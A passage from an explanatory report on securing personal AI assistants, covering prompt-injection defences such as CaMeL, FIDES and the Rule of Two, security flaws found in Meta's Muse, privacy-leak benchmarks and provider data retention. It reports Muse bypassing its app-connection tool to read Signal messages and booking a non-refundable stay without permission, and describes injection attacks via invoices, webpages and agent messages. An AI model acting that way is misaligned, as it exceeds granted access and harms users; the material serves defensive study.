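which means that a payment may go ahead only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted content. The account number came from an email, so the interpreter refuses to send the money.

It would refuse to pay the genuine invoice for the same reason. A better program would take the account number from the user's saved payees:

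```python
payee = saved_payee("plumber")
send_money(recipient=payee, amount=bill.amount)
```

The email now supplies only the amount. The strict rule still blocks the payment, but a household could use a looser one that allows the amount once the user confirms it. A fraudster who inflates the bill could then make her overpay her own plumber, but this would earn the fraudster nothing. If the plumber is new and she has no trusted account number saved for him, the policy should make the assistant stop and ask her, and she should ring him to check.

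Labels also provide some of the protection Norm Hardy wanted for his confused deputy. The right to choose the payee comes from the user's list, so the writer of an invoice can't use that right.

### What the guarantee depends on

A trained model resists most attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If CaMeL's labels and policies are right, untrusted content can't add a step or supply a value that a policy protects. Repeated attempts and clever wording don't weaken this guarantee, because the wording doesn't affect the interpreter.

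The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes in a forum prompt that includes an instruction to forward her invoices, the privileged model will write that step into the program. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, which would bring back the kind of filter that attackers can get around. The tools must also be trustworthy, since a malicious skill from ClawHub can steal passwords as soon as it runs, without changing the plan.

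Someone also has to write a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. A dot can work with thousands of apps, and a person who sets up OpenClaw at home is unlikely to write policies for even a dozen apps.

Information can also leak without appearing in any labelled argument. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a program that uses the quarantined model's answer to choose between two branches. An injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, so anyone who can see which branch ran learns something about the notes. Labelling the data without also tracking the choice of branch doesn't detect this leak. Tallam and Miller note that the number of times a loop runs, an error message or the time a task takes can reveal a secret in the same way. They propose capping such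 loops and handling successes and errors alike.

CaMeL also doesn't protect the user from false instructions in what the assistant tells her. If the assistant summarises a document that contains a false instruction, the summary may repeat it and she may follow it herself. Nor does CaMeL prevent honest mistakes. If the privileged model writes a program that pays the full £480 without checking the quote, the user pays too much even though every label is correct.

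This protection has drawbacks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks on AgentDojo. They also say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they estimate, based on GPT-4's speed, that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. This delay is likely to matter less for an assistant that pays bills overnight than for one that answers questions in a chat.

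### FIDES: letting the assistant look, at a price

Information-flow control is the general method behind CaMeL's labels: software labels data by origin and sensitivity and checks the labels before using or sending it. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, applies it to an assistant that plans as it goes. Each item has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the assistant combines two items x and y into z, the new label is

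$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where ⊔ means the stricter combination of the two. Trusted and untrusted together give untrusted. For confidentiality, only people on both lists may read the result. If the user and the plumber may read the invoice, and the user and her hospital may read an appointment letter, only the user may read a message based on both.

The context has a label too, and it becomes untrusted once the model has read untrusted text. Before a tool call, the software compares the labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the condition as

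$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{for every argument } i$$

Here ℓ is the label of the context that produced the call, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the label of argument i, each π is the strictest label that the policy accepts, and ⊑ means "no stricter than". A payment requires a trusted context and a trusted recipient. Sending data requires either a trusted context or recipients who are all allowed to read the data. The user can therefore have her hospital letter sent to her sister simply by asking.

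If every email made the context untrusted, the assistant could do little after opening the inbox. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract an answer in a fixed format. It can also inspect the full content, but the software then restricts what it can do.

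The format of an answer determines how much an attacker can achieve by corrupting it. A yes-or-no answer gives him two outcomes to choose from, and a choice among the user's five saved payees gives him five. But an answer made up of a British sort code and account number has 14 digits, which allows 100 trillion combinations, including his own account. Asking the quarantined model "Is this the plumber's invoice?" is therefore much safer than asking it "Where should the money go?"

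With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks got through every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough to stop them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. AgentDojo's use of fixed attacks is less of a limitation here than in a test of a trained model, because the policies block actions based on labels, regardless of how the attacker words the injection.

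### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A simpler design can be enough for a simple task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists six ways to separate untrusted content from an agent's decisions. The most restrictive is the action selector, in which the model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the result. This would work for "turn the heating down" but not for any task that requires reading a reply.

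In plan-then-execute, the model chooses all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends keeping that plan unchanged while it runs. An injection then can't add a call, but it can still alter the inputs to the planned calls, which CaMeL's labels guard against. In map-reduce, separate copies of a model each read one item and return a limited answer, such as whether an email contains an invoice. A malicious email can then distort only the answer about that email.

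Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for developers. Until researchers can detect prompt injection reliably, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is similar to Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers actions that send no data out.

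Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or have it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Without access to the inbox, the assistant would be nearly useless for handling the plumber's invoice, and the plumber might not be on a list of trusted senders, so the remaining option is to have a person check the draft. The developer could also change an agent's permissions during a session, for example by letting it search the web first and then permanently removing its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

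| Design | How it handles untrusted content | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The results of actions never reach the model | Nothing through those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model reads it only after fixing the plan | Change the inputs to planned calls |
| Map-reduce | Isolated copies of a model read one item each | Distort the answer about its own item |
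| CaMeL | A model without tools reads it, and labels follow the values | Supply a false value that no policy protects |
| FIDES | Variables hide it, or the model reads it and loses permissions | Influence actions that the policies leave open |
| Rule of Two | The agent gives up one property or works under supervision | Mislead the user, or the person who approves its actions |

Meta's rule is the easiest to apply because a developer can check it without building an interpreter or labelling any data. But it is coarse, treating an email from the plumber and a stranger's spam alike unless the developer writes a list of trusted senders. It also relies on approval in the cases where a personal assistant is most useful. Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings blindly and that background tasks are hard to fit into the rule.

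### When the plan depends on what the assistant reads

The main objection to fixed plans is that many requests can't have one. If the user asks her assistant to complete today's tasks in her to-do app, it has to read the list before it can know what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, with the same final response, completes it whatever the stored data turn out to be. In symbols,

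$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing$$

where D contains every possible state of the data and ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data are d. Sending a saved payee £240 passes this test. "Deal with anything urgent in my inbox" fails it, because two inboxes can require entirely different actions. Much of what assistants advertise belongs to the second kind, including the dot that noticed a price drop and started a refund request.

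A program can allow for some differences in advance. To book the plumber's return visit, it could extract the free times from his booking page, compare them with the user's calendar and take the first match. But if the page has a notice that bookings have moved to a different site, the program has no step for that. The assistant could then ask the user for a new request or read the page itself, which would make its context untrusted.

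Prudentia, a system by Kolluri and colleagues, makes the second option less tiresome. It extends FIDES by telling the planning model which labels and policies apply, so that it can avoid steps the software would block. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted content, which relabels it as trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a trusted context. The user would have to approve ten actions if the assistant simply read the email, but only has to answer once if she endorses it first.

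Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like CaMeL. Those designs seemed to complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, but researchers scored them without human help and compared them with undefended assistants that would need a person to approve risky actions. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure how many approvals an assistant needs and how many tasks it completes with at most k approvals. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no approvals, and cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On another benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals, but all of WASP's tasks are data-independent.

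Those results come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve whatever a successful task required. They didn't test whether people can recognise content they should not endorse. In the forged invoice example, the user would see an ordinary bill and endorse it, and the software would then treat the hidden white text as trusted too. An endorsement screen would at least have to show her the text the model receives. Even then, one careless endorsement would allow ten actions instead of one.

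Tallam and Miller would apply stricter checks to riskier actions. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, and moving a file within the user's own account would need a light confirmation if any of the information was untrusted. Sending email or money would need the full label checks and stronger proof that the user approves. This answers the objection for many household errands, which mostly involve looking things up. It doesn't help someone who wants the assistant to answer her mail while she sleeps, because every reply is a message to an outsider that depends on untrusted text. She has to either accept some risk from the model's judgement or review the drafts herself in the morning.

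### Checking plans in advance, and plans with several agents

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a plan can fail partway through. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could run, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

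CaMeLoT can also check rules about the order of events, which CaMeL's policies don't naturally express because they check one call at a time. One of its examples requires an agent to confirm details about a computer before disconnecting it from a network. A household version might require the user's confirmation before any payment to a new payee, or require the assistant to tell the plumber whenever it cancels his visit. The map represents each loop as if it could run any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's original checks are still needed for facts that appear only when the program runs, such as the actual amount on an invoice.

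Dividing an assistant's work among several agents brings back the problem that CaMeL solved for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a database. One agent reads the database and passes text to a second agent that handles email. If the second agent's privileged model treats that text as its request, the attacker can again control the plan. To prevent this, every message between the agents would have to carry the labels. Meta says that Muse launches "swarms of subagents", so this is a practical concern for personal assistants.

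### How Meta built Muse, and what outsiders found

Meta states in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) that it designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Every user has a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. Inside it, the harness and tools run in a container that Meta calls the runtime cell, which also holds the user's working files. The cell has its own file system and limited access to the operating system, and an attacker who gains full control of the cell doesn't automatically gain full control of the machine.

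The safety services run on the same machine but outside the cell. They include prompt-injection classifiers, a credential store, and the Sentinel, which Sheasha says the agent can't override. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the Sentinel approves network access and actions in connected apps, and adds the real token only when a request leaves. The design combines a sandbox, a limit on outgoing traffic and a credential broker.

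Muse reads strangers' emails, holds private data and sends messages, so it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Under that rule it needs supervision, which Meta provides through the Sentinel and prompts before sensitive actions.

Meta also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders up to $300,000 for a valid report of a flaw, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The top reward is for escaping the virtual machine and reaching Meta's own systems, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Koebler reports that Meta's engineers had found such flaws in the weeks before the launch, and that at least one could have exposed sensitive internal databases. Internal posts describe a rush to fix them, and an anonymous source at Meta called some of the resulting protections "half-baked".

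Outside researchers soon found other problems. In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already on a user's Mac could capture the token that controls her Muse. Meta fixed the app within a day, and Columbus notes that the flaw did not defeat the protections in the cloud. Later that month, a researcher in the bounty programme found a flaw that could have given access to a user's virtual machine, including her emails and files. The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) says that Meta first rated this flaw at the third-highest of five severity levels and decided to add a clearer warning to Muse.

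The most thorough public test came from the security firm NebuSec on 20 November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a malicious page opened by Muse could alter the user's conversations and memories and copy them to an outside server without any approval prompt. NebuSec then extended the attack and gained control of the whole virtual machine, including the credential store and the Sentinel. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed the flaws before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

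Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Meta Muse* that the attack began with a flaw in Muse's built-in browser and didn't depend on persuading the model. Better training against prompt injection would not have stopped it. The Sentinel ran outside the runtime cell but on the same machine, so whoever controlled the machine also controlled the Sentinel. Cornelißen recommends putting such a check on a different machine, and giving stored credentials short lifetimes and few permissions so that a thief can do less with them.

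The damage stayed within one account because NebuSec did not break into the underlying server or other users' machines. Containing it there protects Meta's other customers, but the account's owner would have lost her conversations, her files and the credentials for every account she had connected.

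## Deciding what personal information to disclose, and to whom

FIDES labels each item of data with who may read it, but someone has to decide who that should be. This is necessary even when no attacker is involved. Whenever an assistant replies to a plumber or posts in a family chat, it has to decide what information about the user to share with them.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the theory that a disclosure respects privacy when it fits the norms of the context the information came from. For example, people tell a doctor things they would keep from an employer, and they expect the doctor to handle that information in certain ways. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in a 2004 article, "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context*.

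Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient and subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the condition under which the sender passes it on, which she calls the transmission principle. The condition might be that the recipient keeps the information confidential, that the law requires the disclosure, or that the subject consents. Changing any one of these five elements can turn an acceptable disclosure into a privacy violation.

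Suppose the plumber asks whether he can come on Tuesday. The user's calendar shows a hospital appointment all morning and a free afternoon.

| | Address and free afternoon | Hospital appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Recipient | The plumber | The plumber |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type | Where she lives and when she can let him in | Her health |
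| Condition | He uses it to do the job she hired him for | She recorded it to plan her own day |
| Fits the norm? | Yes | No |

He only needs to know "any time after two." If her sister is driving her home from the hospital, the assistant can tell the sister about the appointment, because the recipient and the purpose are different.

An assistant can't decide who should receive information based only on how secret it is. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) notes that the same item can be appropriate to share with a family group but not with a colleague. Even information that is hardly secret can go to the wrong person. Matt Robb's neighbours know where he lives, but he hadn't agreed to let Muse give his address to a stranger buying a keyboard.

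Consent is only one condition that can justify sharing personal information. If the plumber finds the user unconscious, he should tell the paramedics what he saw without waiting for her permission. And when she connected her calendar so that the assistant could manage her time, she didn't agree to every later use of its contents. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a broad choice made at the start is inadequate for agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

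### How often assistants overshare

Early tests gave models short written situations. In one such test, ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). That figure is now only of historical interest, but a finding from PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, still matters. Models answered questions about privacy norms better than they followed those norms when carrying out a user's instructions. A provider therefore can't establish that an assistant is discreet by asking it what it would do.

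Later benchmarks are closer to real use. AgentDAM (2025) tests whether web agents use or disclose private information that a task doesn't require. CIMemories tests models with persistent memory of the user. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (2025), by CIMemories' first author, Mireshghallah, reports that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models could draw on a persistent store of data. A short trial can therefore make an assistant look safer than it will be after months of use.

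Goel and Gurevych gave 15 agents a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and three other apps. They looked for three kinds of mistake: including private items that sit next to the relevant ones, sending everything when a request is vague, and failing to adjust a message to its recipient. Across 117 scenarios, the agents leaked something 67.9% of the time on average. Two agents that did the tasks well had very different leak rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the task needed in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

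Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks in *AgentCIScope*, across 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and PayPal. Some tasks were office work, such as recruiting. In OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra leaked protected information to an outsider on 36.9% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 43.6% and Kimi K3 on 88.4%, though each completed more than 95% of its tasks. Opus 5's rate was lower in Claude Code, at 32.5%, so the harness matters too. Dots also use GPT-6 Astra, but in OpenAI's own harness, so their rate could differ.

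When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks on which Astra leaked at least once rose to 48.1%. It would have been about 90% if the runs had been independent. As with prompt injection, the failures cluster in certain situations, which developers can study.

The agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. An assistant that behaved this way would keep the user's card number from a plumber but might tell him which hotel she has booked for the weekend. The models seem to be better at recognizing which kinds of data are sensitive than at judging who should receive what.

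These rates don't estimate how often assistants leak in daily life, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial assistant had already leaked, and Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that cause leaks. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves.

In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) test six models on PrivacyBench, their benchmark of 986 sequences of four to eight errands involving mail, calendars and notes. New messages arrive between errands. They deliberately placed sensitive facts near the material each errand needs, but didn't select the errands for leaks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the assistant can complete every errand without telling anyone else. The models got through 68.1% to 89.5% of single errands without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences.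 This drop is roughly what repeated risk predicts. If each errand has an 89.5% chance of being clean, the chance of six clean errands in a row is 0.895<sup>6</sup>, or about 51%.

A user is unlikely to notice these leaks, because 86% to 92% of them happened on errands that the model completed successfully. Staab and colleagues also ran a pilot with OpenClaw and found 87 privacy failures in 240 errands. In one, OpenClaw sent a family reunion itinerary that revealed relatives' health needs and a separation. In another, it told a food bank's coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction.

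### What Meta's employees saw Muse do

Reports about Muse describe several kinds of privacy failure that need different remedies. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters article, draws on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour, many from a group where Meta's employees flag problems. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, though she had not knowingly given it access. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

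Reuters reproduced this with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps. On Android it read the phone's notifications, and on a Mac it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility features. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*.

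Meta called Reuters's examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) adds that, according to Meta, Android users must opt in to notification access and Mac users must confirm their choice twice. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can tap "allow" during set-up without realising that notifications contain the text of private messages. The main fault is that the permission covers every app that sends notifications. A model with better judgement might have left the message alone, but a narrower permission would have stopped the model from reading it.

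Other posts suggested that Muse might be mixing up users' accounts. During a chat about tides and fishing weather, it gave an employee balances for two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Others received messages about childcare they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed. If those details belonged to other people, the separation between accounts had failed, and training the model to be more discreet would not fix it. Muse may instead have invented the details, which would not expose anyone's information but would leave users unable to tell real leaks from fabrications.

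Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that the company had already addressed them. A member of its AI team blamed built-in prompts that push Muse to engage users between sessions. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say by whom. Reuters, however, could not establish whether the data were real. Only Meta could check whether any customer's accounts held those balances that day.

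Poor judgement by the model explains fewer of the reported cases. Constantin mentions an employee who said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, but that was a misjudgement about spending rather than disclosure. Robb's address is still the clearest example of telling an outsider too much. Employees wrote the posts to report problems, and Meta says its staff use different versions of Muse from the public, so the posts can't show how common any of these faults are.

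Muse users also lost control of chats they had shared with appropriate recipients, because the design of the links let other people find them. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 links to content shared from Muse. Each web address contained the chat's title and a string of random characters that should have been hard to guess. But when someone opened a link, a searchable dataset of visited addresses recorded it, and Claroc found the links with a single query. The chats included loan applications and bank transactions. Meta said it had turned the feature off.

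### Giving the acting model less to reveal

When the fault does lie in the model's judgement, one remedy is to give the model that talks to outsiders only the private data it needs for the task. In AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model selects that data before any contact with the outsider. A separate model then conducts the conversation with only that selection. To arrange the plumber's visit, the second model would receive the address and the free afternoon. If the plumber claimed that his insurer required her medical history, the model couldn't reveal it, because it wouldn't have it.

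CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. AirGapAgent instead limits the private data given to the model that holds the conversation. AirGapAgent's weakness is that a person or another model must predict what data the conversation will require. If a plumber asks whether there is a dog in the house, the conversational model may not have the answer and must go back for more data. If the model that selects the data wrongly includes a hospital appointment, the conversational model can still reveal it.

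Forms make the prediction easier because they list the information the recipient wants. In a 2024 design by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, a supervising model approves each field before the assistant fills it in. On a plumber's booking form, the supervising model might approve the address and phone number but refuse the date of birth.

PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, extends this to whole errands. It works out the parts of each planned disclosure before the assistant acts:

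1. It rates how sensitive the requested data are and looks for information that would move from one context to another, such as from a family chat to a public post.
2. It divides the errand into steps and cuts the data into the smallest pieces each step needs. For every piece, it notes whom the data concern, who created them and why. It also notes what each recipient already knows.
3. It simulates what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with that knowledge.
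4. It compares each disclosure with the norms of the context the data came from.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it or consults the user. It can also send the plan back for changes, preferring to leave a detail out, then to make it vaguer, then to mask it.

A separate copy of the model then carries out the approved plan. Unlike FIDES, PrivacyFlow has no software that enforces the plan, so this copy can still depart from it.

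| Model | Sequences without a leak, alone | With PrivacyFlow | Average task score, alone | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 | 0.716 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 | 0.780 |

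Much of the drop in task scores came from incomplete plans rather than from preventing leaks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow introduced 240 new task failures, and 201 of them were on errands where nothing leaked with or without it. In most of those 201 failures, the plan omitted a detail the task needed. Better planning might recover much of the loss without giving up any privacy. PrivacyFlow also took 3.9 times as long.

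Consulting the user improves the scores further. If disclosures the user approved count as acceptable, the share of sequences that were free of leaks and reasonably useful rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. But GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89.4% of errands, and a real person who had to answer that often would have delegated very little. The user in this test was another language model, which accepted most plans.

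Telling a model to protect privacy is easier, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In PrivacyBench, such an instruction changed the share of errands without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different instruction, tested on single messages instead of long errands. That instruction cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 23.3% of responses to 14.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 34.1% to 22.8%, but Opus then left out needed information more often.

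### Training on disclosure decisions

Reinforcement learning can train the model itself to be discreet. CI-RL, a method from Lan and colleagues (2025), gives each training example a list of details the answer should include and a list of details it should leave out. A program searches the answer for those strings and rewards the model accordingly. This check takes little compute, but a search for "hospital" would miss "she's having her scan that morning".

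Tamber and colleagues instead based their reward on human judgement. They recruited 599 people to compare pairs of assistants' messages in invented scenarios. The annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, said which they preferred and explained why. During training, the model writes four new messages for a scenario. A judge, which is an untrained copy of the same model, reads what people said about the original pair and compares the new messages two at a time. The reward for message i is

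$$r_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_{ij}$$

where K is the number of messages (here four) and s<sub>ij</sub>, from −2 to 2, says how much better message i is than message j. Very short messages lose points, since otherwise the model could learn to avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

Training on human judgements cut the share of responses in which Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, leaked information from 56.1% to 28.6%, and it slightly reduced how often the model left out relevant information. Training with CI-RL's reward cut leaks only to 38.3% and raised omissions from 53.4% to 61.5%. With training on human judgements, the share of responses with neither fault rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. That is about half of GPT-5.5's share without this training, so the method has not yet made a small model reliable enough at deciding what to disclose to handle someone's mail. Language models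 generated the scenarios and scored the results.

### Information that gives itself away

An assistant can keep a fact out of its message and still reveal it. Let s be the fact, m the message and k what the recipient already knows. The message gives the fact away to the extent that

$$P(s \mid m, k) > P(s \mid k)$$

which means that the recipient has more reason to believe s after reading m than before. Because k differs between people, the same message can be safe for one recipient and revealing for another. If the user is never free on Tuesday mornings, the plumber learns little. A neighbour who works at a clinic that gives chemotherapy on Tuesday mornings might guess the reason.

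Staab and colleagues found such leaks in their tests. An agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. "Medical hardship" sounds vague, but it is revealing to a hospital that can look up the patient's records. Searching outgoing messages for forbidden words would miss both leaks. PrivacyFlow addresses the problem by simulating the recipient, but the simulation depends on a guess about what the recipient knows, and an assistant usually has little information on which to base that guess.

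Refusals can also reveal information. If the assistant says "I can't discuss her morning" only when there is something to hide, the plumber learns that there is. It is safer for the assistant to always give only the available times, whatever she is doing for the rest of the day.

### Disputed norms and who decides

People often disagree about what counts as a leak. Pairs of Tamber and colleagues' annotators gave the same answer 78.4% of the time, but two people who answered at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

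$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.558, which researchers usually call moderate. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but some is probably real. A benchmark that scores every answer as right or wrong hides this.

Guo and colleagues avoided disputed cases by having a language model judge each disclosure in three roles (someone very strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned) and keeping only the disclosures that all three considered inappropriate. This makes their leaks harder to dismiss, but it leaves out the cases where an assistant most needs guidance. Agreement between roles played by one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. The roles come from a well-known survey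 classification, and Zhang and colleagues note that no evidence shows that it reliably predicts how people react to particular situations.

One response is to learn each user's own norms. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that acceptable disclosure can vary between users in the same context. Zhang and colleagues propose treating this as an assistance game, in which the assistant explains any trade-off it meets between privacy and convenience and learns from the user's reply. They report no experiment, and their approach has the usual difficulty that the assistant must ask questions or watch the user's behaviour to learn the user's preferences.

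For years, researchers have studied a related idea, personalised privacy assistants, which learn a user's preferences and then adjust settings or answer consent requests on the user's behalf. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports on focus groups in which 11 experts and 26 potential users discussed a hypothetical assistant of this kind. Participants liked the idea of saving time and making more precise choices. They mostly wanted the assistant to rely on preferences they had stated, and they disagreed about whether it should also study their behaviour. Users wanted regular reports, a quick way to have their data deleted and the ability to override the assistant's decisions. They also said it shouldn't decide anything without their approval, but giving that approval would take up much of the time the assistant was meant to save. The users were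 all recruited through a Dutch law faculty, so other people may want something different.

Participants also cared whether a public body or a company would provide the assistant, and they wanted to avoid a monopoly. The provider's default settings will determine what the assistant discloses in many cases the user never considers. A company that profits from the user's data has a reason to choose defaults that disclose more of it.

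The user cannot decide everything either, because much of what her assistant knows is about other people. For example, when her sister writes to her on Signal, the message is meant for her, not for her assistant. In November 2026, Signal announced that it would block screenshots by default to stop the assistants built into Apple's and Google's operating systems from reading messages. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data from AI agents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Signal's argument that such capture "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". But any user can turn the block off without the consent of the people who write to her.

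Existing norms are an incomplete guide to what an assistant should disclose. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but allows a new practice to replace them if it better serves the purposes of the context. Assistants that talk to one another have few established norms to follow, and following each other's example could make the problem worse. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs. If the plumber's assistant talks freely about his other customers, the user's assistant may become more willing to mention her hospital appointment.

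## What the provider can see and keep

An assistant can be discreet with other people and still expose everything it handles to the company that runs it. Suppose the user's sister emails to say that she can drive the user home from hospital on Tuesday, but has to leave by four to see her divorce lawyer. The assistant adds the lift to the calendar and tells nobody. Under contextual integrity, the provider is still a recipient of the email, even though the sister wrote only to the user.

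### The path of one email

The email first passes through a connector, software that fetches mail with the user's permission. In Muse, it then goes to the user's virtual machine on Meta's servers. Sheasha calls this machine the "system of record" for the user's data.

To act on the email, the assistant has to send it to the language model. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) explains that Muse's model, and sometimes its browser, can run outside the user's virtual machine. Encryption protects the email in transit, but an ordinary model server has to decrypt it because the model computes on the text itself. The harness also resends the context at every step, so ten more steps can send the sister's email to that server ten more times. Meta's safety classifiers inspect the same traffic.

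Other copies remain after the errand is done. The assistant may save a note about the divorce to memory. Telemetry, the data that software sends its maker about how it is working, may include some of the text if engineers choose to log it. Sheasha writes only that "limited data" leaves the virtual machine for inference (running the model) and telemetry. Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025), which predates Muse, describes how the company's AI products in general handle interactions: web servers pass them to a logger, which writes them to a data warehouse that training can draw on.

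People may also read the email, since providers sometimes need to investigate a failure or suspected misuse. Meta's policy bars the company from accessing users' Muse data, but David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs has acknowledged that access would still be technically possible.

### What the terms promise

In its launch post for Muse, Meta (2026) promised not to share conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its advertising systems. It also said that users could opt out of having their interactions train its models, and *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) confirmed that training is on by default. *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's help page, opting out also keeps earlier interactions out of future development. In its announcement for the EU, Meta said it never trains on interactions containing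 private messages, including emails.

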